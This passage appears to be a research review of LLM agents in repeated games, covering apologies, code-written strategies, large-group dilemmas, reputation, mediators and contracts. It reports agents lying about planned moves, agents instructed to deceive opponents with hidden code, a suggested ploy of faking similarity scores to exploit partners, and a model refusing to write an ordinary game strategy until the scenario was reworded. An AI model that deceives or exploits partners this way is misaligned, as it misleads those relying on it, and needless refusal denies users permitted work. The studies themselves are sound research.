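When Shi and colleagues mixed GPT-5.2 and Claude agents, the agents soon stopped lying but never cooperated. In the first round, nearly all of them said they would order the cheap meal, then ordered the expensive one. By the fourth round, they truthfully announced the expensive meal, and their ratings of each other's trustworthiness had risen from about 1.3 to 4.0 out of 5. Their payoffs stayed at 2.00, the payoff for mutual defection. So agents can rate each other as trustworthy merely because they have become predictable.

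### What follows an apology

Ufeoshi, Di Stefano and colleagues (2026), in *From Apology to Action*, studied apologies by four larger models. They told two copies of the same model how a round of the prisoner's dilemma had ended, and each copy decided whether to send an apology of up to 30 words. Each then saw the other's decision and message and chose its next move. The prompt described the earlier moves as choices, so a copy that apologised for defecting was apologising for deliberate exploitation rather than an accident.

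GPT-5.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro almost always apologised after defecting and rarely after cooperating. Mistral Large 3 also apologised almost every time the other agent had exploited it. Claude Opus 4.8 was less consistent, and whether it apologised depended on earlier apologies. After it alone had defected, it apologised about 70% of the time if both agents had apologised in the previous round, but only 23% of the time if only it had apologised.

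The next table gives the share of cooperative moves that followed an apology:

| Model | Apologiser, after defecting alone | Its partner | Apologiser, after mutual defection | Its partner |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 73% | 76% | 79% | 87% |
| GPT-5.5 | 96% | 66% | 100% | 100% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 99% | 46% | 99% | 100% |
| Mistral Large 3 | 48% | 21% | 49% | 50% |

An apology from Claude was a fairly good sign that it would cooperate. When it did not apologise after defecting alone, it cooperated only 41% of the time. Mistral was less likely to cooperate after mutual defection if it apologised, since it cooperated 94% of the time when it did not. GPT-5.5 and Gemini almost always apologised after defecting, so there are almost no cases without an apology to compare.

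After mutual defection, GPT-5.5 and Gemini returned to cooperation far more often than the neutral Gemma agents, which did so only 22% of the time even with messages. Gemma's low rate may therefore be due to the model's small size. But the newer models were responding to a description of a single round, while the Gemma agents were responding to a long history of real defections.

Gemini's partners defected more than half the time after an apology for exploitation. This isn't necessarily a failure, because a victim that plays contrite tit-for-tat also retaliates once before cooperation resumes. Ufeoshi and colleagues collected only one further move, so we can't tell whether the partners would have stopped after one retaliation or kept defecting.

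In a second experiment, an apologising agent could also take over some of the other's penalty points. (The payoffs were penalties, so lower was better.) These are the results after an agent had defected alone, out of 30 cases per model:

| Model | Cases with compensation | Mutual cooperation after compensation |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 29 | 29 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 8 | 8 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 14 | 3 |
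| Mistral Large 3 | 30 | 1 |

Gemini's results suggest that compensation can persuade a partner to cooperate. In the 22 cases without compensation, Gemini always cooperated on the next move, but its partner did so only four times. Gemini's average payment was 5 points, which splits the exploited agent's 10-point penalty equally. Claude's results show the opposite pattern, with mutual cooperation in 9 of the 16 cases without compensation. The models chose when to pay, so neither comparison proves that payment had an effect. The payments were also somewhat artificial, because the experiment ended after the next move and the adjusted penalties didn't count toward a final score.

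Some apparent bad faith was probably confusion. After its partner had exploited it, Mistral often proposed that both agents choose option A to rebuild cooperation, although option A was defection. It then chose option A in all 30 cases of the second experiment. Claude sometimes made the same mistake. An agent that misreads the options can damage cooperation while doing what it said it would do, and a partner that checks only for broken promises would not notice the problem.

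### A concession without words

An agent can also try to make amends through its moves. Yao, Chen and Zhang (2026) tested this in *Competition and Cooperation of LLM Agents in Games* with two Gemini agents that repeatedly chose how much to produce. The more they produced in total, the less each unit earned. If both produced 3.75 units, each made a profit of about 28.1. In the Nash equilibrium of a single round, both produce 5 units and each earns 25. The agents started at 5 units and gradually cut production to 3.75 by round 5.

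In round 6 the researchers made one agent produce 5.625 units, the most profitable response to the other's 3.75. This would earn it about 31.6 and leave the other with 21.1. The other agent retaliated by producing 5. In round 7 the researchers cut the first agent's production to 2.5, below its cooperative share, and the other went back to 3.75. Yao and colleagues call the cut an apology, though it came without a message.

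The sequence resembles contrition, but Yao and colleagues present only one run, with no comparison run in which the betrayal was not followed by a concession. The agent might have returned to 3.75 without one, as a generous player would. It may also have been following instructions. The cooperative prompt they print for a related bidding game includes instructions to match a cooperative opponent and punish one that exploits the agent.

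## Experiments in which language models write strategies as code

In most experiments so far, a language model chose its moves one at a time. A model can instead write its whole strategy before the game starts, as entrants in Axelrod's tournaments did. It describes the strategy in words, it or another model turns the description into a Python function, and the functions play each other.

Having language models write strategies as code lets people read the rules in advance and makes experiments with large groups practical. A 20-round game between 256 agents would require 5,120 model answers if a model chose every move, but stored programs can play it without any.

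A program can't revise its rule during play, and in these experiments it can't send messages. The translation from description to code can also go wrong, so that the program doesn't do what the description specifies.

### The first experiment with pairs

Willis, Du and colleagues (2025), in *Will Systems of LLM Agents Cooperate*, had GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet write aggressive, cooperative and neutral strategies for the repeated prisoner's dilemma. They used three kinds of prompt. A plain prompt explained the game, a self-criticism prompt also made the model criticise and rewrite its strategy, and a story prompt disguised the game as a scenario such as a trade negotiation. Claude often refused to write an aggressive strategy for one draft story, about academics deciding whether to share their findings, so the researchers moved the story to commercial engineering, which solved the problem.

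Each model wrote 25 strategies per attitude and prompt, and GPT-4o translated all of them into code. The programs then played matches of 1,000 rounds with the standard payoffs, with and without a 10% chance that each move would flip. These are the average payoffs per round to the program named first, for the plain prompt:

| Pairing | GPT-4o | GPT-4o, errors | Claude 3.5 | Claude 3.5, errors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
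| Cooperative against cooperative | 3.00 | 2.62 | 2.99 | 2.07 |
| Cooperative against aggressive | 1.55 | 1.69 | 1.41 | 1.53 |
| Aggressive against cooperative | 2.09 | 2.17 | 1.42 | 1.45 |
| Aggressive against aggressive | 1.81 | 1.52 | 1.56 | 1.51 |

Most cooperative and neutral programs opened with cooperation and then played much like tit-for-tat. Aggressive programs typically opened with defection, and they earned less against a cooperative partner than a cooperative program did. But in games without errors, aggressive programs did better against each other than a cooperative program did against them, so a population of aggressive programs could resist a few cooperative newcomers.

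Errors hurt Claude's cooperative programs badly, lowering their average to 2.07, below the 2.25 that two tit-for-tat players or two random players would get. With the story prompt they averaged 2.51, perhaps because Claude could recognise accidental defections more easily in a realistic setting. GPT-4o's cooperative programs averaged 2.74 with that prompt, the same as two generous tit-for-tat players would if they forgave a third of defections.

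Willis and colleagues then simulated how the attitudes would spread, using a Moran process. Each of twelve agents has an attitude and draws a random program of that kind for every match. After all the agents have played each other, the simulation picks one to copy, with probability proportional to its total score, and replaces a random agent with the copy. This repeats until only one attitude is left. If scores made no difference, an attitude's chance of taking over would equal its share of the starting population. Aggression would therefore take over in a third of the runs if the three attitudes started with equal numbers, and in two thirds if eight of the twelve agents started out aggressive.

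From an equal start, aggressive programs took over in 4 to 19% of runs without errors and 15 to 37% with errors, depending on the model and prompt. Although the table shows that errors made aggression a worse reply to aggression, errors lowered the cooperative programs' scores more. With the plain prompt, two cooperative programs lost 0.38 points a round with GPT-4o and 0.92 with Claude, while no aggressive program's average fell by more than 0.29. This shrank the cooperative programs' advantage, so chance decided more of the runs.

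### Newer models and Chinese models

In May 2026, Zúñiga Bolívar (2026) repeated the experiment with four newer models from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI. In August, Zúñiga Bolívar (2026), in *Not a Monolith*, did the same with four Chinese models, whose 1,800 strategies cost $39.90 to generate. Both studies ran each simulation 500 times, compared with 100 in the original. The table gives the share of runs that ended with only aggressive programs, for the plain prompt:

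| Model | Equal start | Equal start, errors | Aggressive majority | Aggressive majority, errors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *If scores made no difference* | *33%* | *33%* | *67%* | *67%* |
| GPT-4o | 14% | 16% | 66% | 59% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 4% | 15% | 36% | 41% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 2% | 24% | 12% | 60% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 2% | 20% | 24% | 61% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 14% | 31% | 36% | 63% |
| GPT-5.4 Mini | 2% | 14% | 22% | 52% |
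| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 9% | 42% | 37% | 75% |
| Qwen3-Max | 1% | 44% | 19% | 77% |
| Kimi K2.5 | 2% | 28% | 17% | 59% |
| GLM-5.1 | 8% | 35% | 45% | 72% |

In games without errors, all three studies found that aggressive programs took over from an equal start less often than chance would predict, across all 30 combinations of model and prompt. Errors made these takeovers more frequent in every combination.

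The studies differ on whether errors give aggressive programs an advantage or only remove their disadvantage. In games with errors and an equal start, aggressive programs beat the 33% chance level in one of six combinations in the 2025 study, three of 12 in the May 2026 study and seven of 12 in the August 2026 study. Both 2026 studies used separate sets of programs written for the games with errors, so lack of warning doesn't explain the cooperative programs' poor results. Those programs evidently did not apply the well-known remedies in section two, such as forgiving a share of defections, well enough.

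Zúñiga Bolívar emphasises a different count, the number of combinations in which the cooperative attitude won most often. It was 10 of 12 for the May models and six of 12 for the Chinese ones. (The August paper compares its six with nine, the May figure before a correction.) The difference between 10 and six means little, because the neutral attitude won most often in every other combination, and neutral programs behave almost exactly like cooperative ones. The count for the Chinese models also rose from six to nine when Zúñiga Bolívar had a different model translate just eight of every 75 of their strategies.

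That check was part of an attempt to fix a weakness in the May study, where each company's model translated its own strategies, so poor code could have been mistaken for a poor strategy. In August, GPT-5.4 Mini translated all the strategies. The share of aggressive takeovers changed by at most about four points in the check. This is reassuring, but it is not a strong test because about nine tenths of the programs stayed the same.

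*Not a Monolith* concludes that Chinese laboratories differ from one another, with Qwen and Kimi resisting aggressive takeover better than DeepSeek and GLM. The gap between Qwen's 1% takeover rate and DeepSeek's 9% is statistically significant, but all 500 runs drew on the same set of programs, so the test doesn't show whether Qwen would write an equally resistant set if asked again. Changing the prompt mattered as much as changing the laboratory, since Qwen's rate rose from 1% to 14% with the story prompt. With errors, Qwen's plain-prompt programs had the highest rate of aggressive takeover among the ten models.

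All three studies warn that self-criticism makes aggressive strategies more effective. In the two 2026 studies, the self-criticism prompt narrowed the payoff gap between aggressive and cooperative programs for all eight models. The aggressive programs earned more, but largely because they cooperated more. Two aggressive programs by Claude Sonnet 4.6 averaged 1.00 a round with the plain prompt and 2.43 with self-criticism. When aggressive programs started in the majority, they took over in 59% of runs with self-criticism, up from 12%, but each takeover did far less damage.

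### Programs that read the opponent's code

The programs in these studies saw only past moves. Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner also gave each program its opponent's code, as in the theory of program equilibrium. In their prediction test, the best model was right about 88% of the time, which suggests that models can use such code. The result didn't depend much on recognising famous strategies by name, as o4-mini was still right 84% of the time when the researchers replaced every name in the code with a random string. Programs that randomise were harder to predict.

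The test covers only how strategies play against a partner that always cooperates, and an agent needs to know more than that. Tit-for-tat, grim and always-cooperate strategies all cooperate with such a partner, so a model could score perfectly without being able to tell which of them it could exploit.

Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner had pairs of Kimi K2 agents play ten matches of ten rounds each. Before each match after the first, each agent saw its opponent's previous program and the past results, then wrote a new program. The researchers gave the agents one of three instructions: maximise your score, maximise it as cooperatively as possible without deceiving anyone, or maximise it and deceive the opponent where that helps.

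The programs analysed their opponent's code most in the first match. After that they relied mainly on past moves, and in the prisoner's dilemma they became simpler and closer to tit-for-tat. The models still studied their opponents between matches, so the programs had less need to do so during play. GPT-4o classified only 9.9% of the later programs as showing no reaction to the opponent's previous program.

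Agents instructed to be deceptive tried to exploit their opponents most often but did not substantially outscore them. Cooperative agents lost some points to the other two types and mostly responded with defensive measures. One deceptive agent planned to hide a search through possible moves behind a decoy function and a misleading comment, but its program contains neither, and the search is easy to follow.

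Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner then used replicator dynamics to find which type of agent would spread. In the prisoner's dilemma, a population of cooperative agents was stable, but so was a population of deceptive ones. In the Coin Game, two players move around a grid collecting red and blue coins. A player gains 1 point for taking any coin, but if it is the other player's colour, the other player loses 2 points. Only the plain score-maximisers survived in this game. Readable code therefore didn't guarantee cooperation, and the outcome depended on the game and, in the prisoner's dilemma, on the starting population.

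A smaller experiment suggests that agents may be able to cooperate even when their code isn't identical. The researchers told DeepSeek-V3 to write programs that use simple text analysis to cooperate with similar programs. Pairs of programs written separately cooperated in 85.5% of moves, whereas two versions of CliqueBot with different text would always defect against each other. But the same model wrote both programs in each pair from the same instructions, and the programs faced no opponent designed to imitate them.

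Analysing code during play has a poor record. Glass describes a 2013 tournament for programs that received each other's code, in which the top three ignored the code and moved at random. In Glass's own tournament of strategies written in ordinary language, all seven conditional strategies outscored both always sharing and always taking. This was fairly easy because a player gained about five times as much from receiving a share as it lost by giving one, and only one of the nine strategies always took.

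### Why retaliation loses its aim in a group

In the apple-harvesting game of the previous section, agents couldn't withhold cooperation from the deceiver alone. We can calculate what this means for a rule like tit-for-tat in a simpler public goods game with six agents. Each agent has one unit, which it can keep or contribute. The game doubles the contributions and divides them equally among all six, so each contributed unit gives every agent a third of a unit. Since a contributor gets back only a third of its own unit, it would do better to keep it, whatever the others do. But each agent ends up with two units if everyone contributes and only one if nobody does.

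Suppose one agent defects, and another answers by defecting in the next round:

| Situation | Defector | Retaliator | Each of the other four |
|---|---|---|---|
| All six contribute | 2.00 | 2.00 | 2.00 |
| One agent defects | 2.67 | 1.67 | 1.67 |
| A second agent retaliates | 2.33 | 2.33 | 1.33 |
| Nobody contributes | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |

The retaliation lowers the payoffs of the defector and each of the four innocent agents by a third of a unit. The defector still gets more than the 2 it got when everyone contributed, and its payoff doesn't fall below 2 until three of the five others have stopped contributing. If agents can see only how many others contributed, the innocent agents can't tell retaliation from a second unprovoked defection. If they respond by defecting too, cooperation ends.

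A group version of tit-for-tat therefore needs a threshold, such as "contribute if at least four of the other five did". This rule lets a single defector collect 2.67 in every round. Raising the threshold to all five prevents this, but then one defection leads everybody to stop contributing.

The strict rule does deter deliberate defection, even in large groups. If all the others stop contributing for good after one defection, a defector gains 1 − 2/n in the first round, where n is the size of the group, and loses 1 in every later round. Cooperation then holds if

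δ ≥ (n − 2)/(2n − 2),

which is 0.40 for six agents, 0.49 for 64 and never more than 1/2. The difficulty is that nobody may slip. If each agent errs 1% of the time, a round passes without an error 94% of the time with six agents but only 53% of the time with 64. A single program with an unusual rule can set off the same collapse.

### Three games for larger groups

In *Evaluating Collective Behaviour of Hundreds of LLM Agents*, Willis, Zhao and colleagues (2026) tested the programs that models write for such groups. The paper's first version, from February 2026, covers six models and groups of 4, 16, 64 and 256. A revised version covers Claude Haiku 4.5, which was also in the first version, and the newer Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite and GPT-5.4 Mini. Each of these three models wrote 512 programs for every combination of two attitudes and three games, 9,216 in total. The researchers told the models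 that the players were anonymous, could not communicate and would see only how many others had cooperated.

The public goods game was the one described above, with contributions always doubled. In the collective risk game, everyone receives 2 if at least half the group contributes, and anyone who doesn't contribute also keeps 1. The best result is for exactly half to contribute. At that point no contributor gains by stopping, because the group would miss its target, so the agents mainly have to work out who contributes, with no way to discuss it.

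In the common resource game, agents harvest a shared stock such as fish or timber. A restrained agent takes half as much as a greedy one. If all are restrained, they take half the stock and it grows back completely, so each agent earns 2 in every round. If all are greedy, they use up the stock in the first round, so each earns 4 in that round and nothing afterwards. One greedy agent among four reduces the next round's stock by 16%, but one among 64 reduces it by less than 1%.

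Because the strategies are code, we can trace how selfish agents get stuck defecting. For each model, the revised paper prints the selfish public goods program closest to that model's average. All three programs defect first and contribute only after enough others have contributed. A group of copies of any one program would therefore never contribute, even though each program contains instructions for cooperating.

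Gemini's selfish programs were nevertheless the most successful in the public goods game, because many other programs in the set started by contributing. Groups made up only of Gemini's selfish programs still did fairly well, whereas groups of GPT-5.4 Mini's selfish programs came close to the worst possible result. But Gemini had no general advantage, since in the common resource game even its cooperative programs reached only half of the possible welfare in groups of 64.

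The February version includes a clearer case of failed coordination, in which GPT-5 Mini's programs did extremely badly in the collective risk game in groups of 16 or more. Some relied on a rota, for example that even-numbered players contribute in even-numbered rounds, and defected to punish anyone who didn't follow it. The prompt had ruled out such prior arrangements, and the other programs weren't written to follow the rota.

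The same version concludes that newer models tend to produce worse outcomes for the group when users ask for selfish behaviour, but the evidence is weak. Mistral 7B, one of the older models, wrote nearly the same programs whichever attitude the researchers requested, so its "exploitative" programs may have cooperated because it couldn't follow the instruction. Mistral and Llama 3.1 70B also failed to turn some of their descriptions into working code, which probably left them with simpler programs.

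### What happens when users copy high earners

Willis and colleagues then simulated a population of users, each of whom picks a model and an attitude. In every generation, the users' programs play four games. Each user then compares scores with one other user and may copy that user's choices. The chance of copying is 50% if their scores are equal and higher if the other user did better. Users occasionally change model or attitude at random, and anyone who switches gets a new program. The simulation ran for 2,000 generations and the researchers repeated it 100 times.

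The next table gives the averages for the last 100 generations. Welfare runs from 0% for the worst possible group payoff to 100% for the best.

| Game | Welfare, groups of 4 | Welfare, groups of 64 | Cooperative users, groups of 4 | Cooperative users, groups of 64 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Public goods | 65% | 4% | 40% | 11% |
| Collective risk | 57% | 23% | 18% | 9% |
| Common resource | 91% | 15% | 56% | 19% |

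The 23% score in the collective risk game is no better than universal defection, which scores about 24% on this scale in a group of 64. The worst possible outcome, in which contributions just miss the target and are wasted, scores lower than both.

Small groups did better partly because some consisted entirely of cooperative users. If half the population is cooperative, about one in 16 randomly formed groups of four has no selfish member. Users in such groups earn a lot, and others copy them. Random groups of 64 almost always include selfish users, who share in the gains that cooperative users produce.

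The incentives also changed with group size. Since the game always doubles contributions, a contributor gets back half of its own unit in a group of four but only 3% of it in a group of 64. The fall in welfare from 65% to 4% therefore reflects both the larger group and the greater loss from contributing. Separating the two effects would require increasing the multiplication factor with group size, so that a contributor always loses the same share of its unit.

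Cooperation fared much better in the studies of pairs than in those of larger groups, even with similar models, probably in part because a program in a pair can withhold cooperation from an aggressive partner without hurting anyone else. Zúñiga Bolívar notes the contrast but does not explain it.

### Would real users do the same?

These simulations can serve as a forecast only if users copy whoever earns most. Willis and colleagues acknowledge that their model leaves out brand loyalty, the cost of switching and any preference unrelated to payoffs, and they present the results as a sign of risk rather than a prediction.

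Of these omissions, switching costs that make everyone slower to change would mostly delay the outcome, but preferences unrelated to payoffs could change it, because they weaken the link between what a model earns and how many people use it. The researchers tested a weaker link by making copying a quarter as sensitive to differences in score. Welfare in groups of 64 was then 19% in the public goods game, 26% in the collective risk game and 24% in the common resource game. Welfare was slightly better but still poor, so moderate loyalty would probably not prevent the decline.

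Users would also need to know what others earn. A travel company can measure how quickly the web service answers its own assistant, but it rarely sees a competitor's results. This gives limited protection, because users can notice the gain from defecting in their own scores. In a public goods group of 64, a user who switches from contributing to defecting gains 0.97 a round unless the others react.

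A more doubtful assumption is that each user separately chooses an attitude. Many people would leave the assistant on its default setting, so the developer would choose for all of them. Suppose one developer's assistants make up a share s of a public goods group. If they all contribute, each of their users contributes 1 and gets back 2s from those contributions, so they gain whenever s is above one half. A developer with most of the market therefore has a reason to make its assistants cooperate, even though each user would gain by switching to selfish behaviour. If the market is split among many small developers, none of them has this reason.

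Users who ask for cooperation may not get it, depending on the word they use. The researchers described the cooperative attitude as "altruistic", "benevolent", "collective" or "prosocial". In the common resource game, all three models wrote programs for "collective" that were closer to their selfish programs than to their programs for the other three words.

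## Experiments comparing repeated play with reputation, mediators and contracts

In the previous section's groups, an agent could respond to a defector only by withholding its own contribution, which hurt everyone else too. The operator of a marketplace or shared service can instead change the rules of the agents' interaction, for example by publishing each agent's record, offering to move on the agents' behalf, or letting them sign contracts with penalties. *CoopEval* (Tewolde, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) compared these arrangements with repeated play, using the same models and games throughout.

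### The models and the games

The six models were Claude Sonnet 4.5, GPT-5.2, GPT-4o, Qwen3-30B and two versions of Gemini 3 Flash, one with reasoning and one without. Each model had instructions to maximise its own total points. Every combination of models played each game three times, which produced more than 50,000 decisions.

The prisoner's dilemma had payoffs of 3, 2, 1 and 0. In a public goods game, three players could contribute to a pool that grew by half and was then split equally. In the traveller's dilemma, two sellers each picked a price from 2 to 5. If the prices matched, both earned that price. Otherwise the cheaper seller earned the lower price plus 2 and the other earned it minus 2, so each wanted to undercut the other until both charged 2. In the trust game, an investor decided whether to hand over more money and a business decided whether to share the returns. Both earned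 10 if they cooperated and 4 if they didn't, but the business earned 20 if it kept the returns.

### Four arrangements for the prisoner's dilemma

With repeated play, there is an 80% chance of another round after each one, and each agent sees the last three rounds. Against a grim player, which cooperates until the other agent defects and then always defects, an agent that always cooperates earns an average of 2/(1 − 0.8) = 10 points. One that always defects earns an average of 3 + 0.8/(1 − 0.8) = 7.

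**Reputation.** The agents change partners every round, so the victim of a defection may never get to retaliate. But later partners can see each agent's record. If they all defect against an agent that has defected, the totals are again 10 and 7. This is called indirect reciprocity, in which agents help those who have helped others.

A record of an agent's moves may not show why it defected. Suppose A defects against B because B has exploited others. If C sees only A's moves, C can't tell this punishment from an unprovoked defection. *Talk, Judge, Cooperate* (2026) distinguishes image scoring, which is based only on an agent's own past actions, from second-order norms, which also depend on the reputation of the agent it was dealing with. Tewolde and colleagues tested a short record of the partner's own recent games and an extended one that adds the histories of the partner's earlier partners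 and of those partners' own partners.

**Mediation.** A mediator is a program that moves for any agent that delegates to it, following a rule the agents know in advance. A good rule here is to cooperate if both agents delegate and to defect if only one does:

| | Other delegates | Other cooperates | Other defects |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Agent delegates** | 2, 2 | 3, 0 | 1, 1 |
| **Agent cooperates** | 0, 3 | 2, 2 | 0, 3 |
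| **Agent defects** | 1, 1 | 3, 0 | 1, 1 |

An agent never earns less by delegating than by defecting, and it earns 2 instead of 1 if the other agent delegates too. The mediator must defect on behalf of a lone delegator. If it cooperated, the other agent could choose not to delegate, defect and earn 3.

**Contracts.** A contract adds payments between the agents that depend on their moves. Suppose both sign one that makes a defector pay the other agent 2 points:

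| | Other cooperates | Other defects |
|---|---|---|
| **Agent cooperates** | 2, 2 | 2, 1 |
| **Agent defects** | 1, 2 | 1, 1 |

Cooperating now earns 2 and defecting earns 1, whatever the other agent does. Any payment above 1 would make cooperation the dominant move.

The models had to design the mediators and contracts themselves. Each player proposed one, all the players voted on the proposals, and the winning proposal applied to that game. A contract took effect only if every player then signed it.

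### What the theorem guarantees

Tewolde and colleagues prove that all four arrangements can support cooperation. Suppose every player strictly prefers some outcome to a Nash equilibrium of the original game, as both players prefer mutual cooperation to mutual defection. Each arrangement then has an equilibrium with that outcome's payoffs, provided that δ is high enough for repetition and reputation. The equilibrium is subgame perfect, meaning that each player's plan remains its best choice from every point in the game, even points that play should never reach.

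The proof adapts grim to each arrangement, so that after any departure from a cooperative plan, everyone returns to the original equilibrium. With a mediator, for example, the agents plan to propose and approve the rule above, and to delegate only if that rule wins the vote. With reputation, each agent labels the others good or bad much as contrite tit-for-tat does, except that a bad agent can't become good again by cooperating.

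Agents can apply these labels correctly only if they have extended records that go back to the first round. For short records, and for histories that stop after a few rounds, as in the experiments, Tewolde and colleagues prove only that a cooperative Nash equilibrium exists. Mutual defection remains an equilibrium, as with the folk theorem. For example, if each agent expects the other to reject every contract, neither gains by signing one.

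### How the models scored

Tewolde and colleagues put the payoffs on a scale from 0, when everyone defects, to 1, when everyone cooperates. The last column gives their averages across the four games. The other columns show the average payoffs in each game, converted to the same scale.

| Arrangement | Prisoner's dilemma | Public goods | Traveller's dilemma | Trust game | All four |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
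| None (a single round) | 0.10 | 0.03 | 0.06 | 0.09 | 0.07 |
| Repetition | 0.77 | 0.33 | 0.36 | 0.89 | 0.59 |
| Reputation, short record | 0.41 | 0.17 | 0.04 | 0.67 | 0.32 |
| Reputation, extended record | 0.36 | 0.10 | 0.02 | 0.43 | 0.23 |
| Mediation | 0.83 | 0.47 | 0.67 | 0.81 | 0.70 |
| Contracts | 0.84 | 0.88 | 0.71 | 0.78 | 0.80 |

Contracts' lead over mediation comes almost entirely from the public goods game. The two performed about equally in the prisoner's dilemma, and repetition did best in the trust game. The public goods game has three players, and a contract can charge only the defector. A mediator that contributes only if all three players delegate withdraws everyone's contribution when one doesn't, and GPT-4o and Qwen often didn't delegate.

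The averages also don't show which agents gained. Contracts can move points between agents, so the Gemini model without reasoning averaged 1.14 with contracts, more than it would have scored under full cooperation, while Claude averaged 0.56. In the public goods game, Claude earned 0.85 points, less than the 1 point it would have earned if everyone had defected, although this result varied a lot between repetitions. Outsiders can also lose, since a score of 1 in the traveller's dilemma means that both sellers charge the highest price.

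### One round compared with many

With no arrangement, every model except GPT-4o defected almost all the time. Pal and colleagues found steady cooperation with neutral prompts, but their models expected more rounds, and Claude and GPT-4o always defected when the prompt described only one. We would expect both results from models that can tell a single-round game from a repeated one.

The effect of telling Claude to maximise its points is harder to reconcile across the two studies. When Pal and colleagues gave this instruction, Claude defected in every situation, even though the game was repeated. Tewolde and colleagues gave much the same instruction, yet Claude scored 0.81 in their repeated prisoner's dilemma. They also told Claude that the other player would see each move and might respond to it. They used a newer version of Claude and had most models reason step by step, whereas Pal and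 colleagues required a single-letter answer. Any of these differences could explain the conflicting results, and neither study separates their effects.

### Why longer records did not help

Reputation did poorly partly because the models did little to reward a good record. They cooperated less with a partner that had cooperated in the previous round than with one that had no record. They did punish bad records, defecting 80 to 100% of the time against a partner that had just defected.

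In *A Science of Cooperation Infrastructure*, Tewolde suggests that the agents also lacked a way to agree on what a record meant. The extended record could in principle distinguish fair punishment from aggression, but the models received it as a nested list of games, cut off after three rounds. This gave them more to read but not enough history to label every agent correctly. They mentioned uncertainty about the other players in their reasoning in 58% of cases, more than under any other arrangement.

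Changing partners also spreads the damage from an erratic agent. GPT-4o's random defections affect one partner in a repeated pair, but when partners rotate, each agent that retaliates gets a defection on its own record, which the next partner may misread.

The case against extended records is weaker than the averages suggest, because nearly two thirds of the gap comes from the trust game. In further tests on the prisoner's dilemma, extended records did slightly better than short ones when both covered two rounds (1.54 points against 1.49) and when δ was 0.9 (1.41 against 1.32). Extended records did seem to score lower when they covered more rounds, averaging 1.54 points with two rounds of history, 1.36 with three and 1.41 with four. *The Memory Curse* (2026) also reports that longer recall reduces cooperation between language models.

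Another result suggests that the models weren't calculating the value of a reputation. With short records, they earned 1.54 points when δ was 0.7 and 1.32 when it was 0.9, although a good reputation is worth more at the higher δ because the game is more likely to continue.

Other reputation systems might do better. *The Reciprocity Gradient* (2026) describes an experiment in which gossip in ordinary language sustained cooperation among self-interested models. But such a system depends on agents judging reputations soundly. *Indirect reciprocity beyond pairwise interactions* (2026) finds that under all the stable cooperative norms for groups, agents help if everyone in the group has a good reputation and stop if anyone has a bad one. It also finds that current language models judge reputations too forgivingly to prevent exploitation reliably.

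### What happens when high earners spread

Tewolde and colleagues next used replicator dynamics to simulate users moving to the models that earned most. All six models started with equal shares.

| Arrangement | Average score at equal shares | Average score after selection |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.07 | 0.02 |
| Repetition | 0.59 | 0.99 |
| Mediation | 0.70 | 1.00 |
| Contracts | 0.80 | 1.00 |

They could not run this test for reputation, because its scores come from a changing mix of partners and don't show how each model does against each of the others.

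With no arrangement, GPT-4o sometimes cooperated, which raised its partners' payoffs but lowered its own, so it died out. Under the other arrangements, selection worked against models that failed to cooperate. For example, an agent that refuses to delegate when its partner delegates gets 1 instead of 2. GPT-4o averaged 0.24 with mediation, compared with 0.87 for Gemini with reasoning. As the less successful models disappeared, the rest met cooperative partners more often and their scores rose. In Willis and colleagues' large groups, copying high earners favored defection, because a defector earned more than the cooperators around it.

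The simulation could only change the shares of six existing models. None was built to exploit a mediator or a contract, and selection might favour a model that could do so.

### Telling a model how similar its partner is

Agents might also cooperate because they expect to think alike. Oesterheld, Treutlein and colleagues (*Similarity-based cooperative equilibrium*, 2023) studied agents that see a single number measuring how much their programs differ, instead of each other's full code. Kundu, Tewolde and colleagues (*Do LLMs Take Care of Their Own?*, 2026) tried a similar idea with nine language models. They told each model that its partner's decision-making was, for example, 70% similar to its own, then had it play one round of the prisoner's dilemma with the same payoffs as in *CoopEval*.

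Suppose a model treats the similarity s as the chance that its partner will make the same choice, and assumes the partner will defect otherwise. Cooperating then earns 2s on average, while defecting earns 1, so cooperating is better if s is above 1/2. In one answer, Gemini wrote this threshold as (T − R)/(T − P), which is also grim's threshold for δ.

Evidential decision theorists accept this reasoning because a model's own choice is evidence of what a similar partner will do. Causal decision theorists object that the choice doesn't affect the partner's move, and that defecting earns 1 more than cooperating whatever the partner does.

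Six of the nine models always defected at 0% similarity and always cooperated above a threshold between 60% and 80%. GPT-5.4 mini defected even at 100%. Claude Haiku 4.5 cooperated 70% of the time at 80% similarity but never at 100%, and GPT-4o sometimes cooperated and sometimes defected at every level. In a three-player public goods game, only Gemini, out of five models, still cooperated at high rates.

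The source of the score had little effect on most models' choices. When the prompt said that the score came from comparing random coin tosses or die rolls, only DeepSeek and Gemma largely disregarded it, and even they cooperated about 25% and 67% of the time, respectively, when the score was 100%. A company could therefore invent a high score for its agent, have the agent defect, and collect 3 points from a partner that cooperated because of the score.

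The models also overestimated their similarity. On Humanity's Last Exam, a test of expert knowledge, their answers differed so much that the measured similarity scores led to almost constant defection and an average of 1.02 points. When the models rated their similarity themselves after reading the answers and reasoning, the average rose to 1.62.

Scores based on moral or personality questions led to about 1.72 points, or 0.72 on the *CoopEval* scale. Kundu and colleagues rank this just above mediation, but they use mediation's *CoopEval* average across all four games. In the prisoner's dilemma alone, repetition, mediation and contracts all scored higher, at 0.77 to 0.84, although the two studies tested different models.

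Similarity may affect cooperation even when agents aren't given a similarity score. *Representational Similarity and Model Behavior in Multi-Agent Interaction* compared 276 pairs of models in eight games and found more cooperation between models whose internal representations were more alike. Agents built on the same model might therefore cooperate more easily with each other than with agents built on other models.

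### Who enforces the rules

In *CoopEval*, the experiment's own software ran the mediator and collected the contract payments, so there was no risk of cheating or failure in either role. In practice, a mediator needs an operator with authority to act for the agents, and the agents must trust the operator to follow the published rule. The web service in the travel example could be that operator, scheduling the requests of every assistant that delegates to it. A contract needs someone to detect breaches and collect payments. The service's log could provide evidence of a breach, but a false entry would make an honest company pay.

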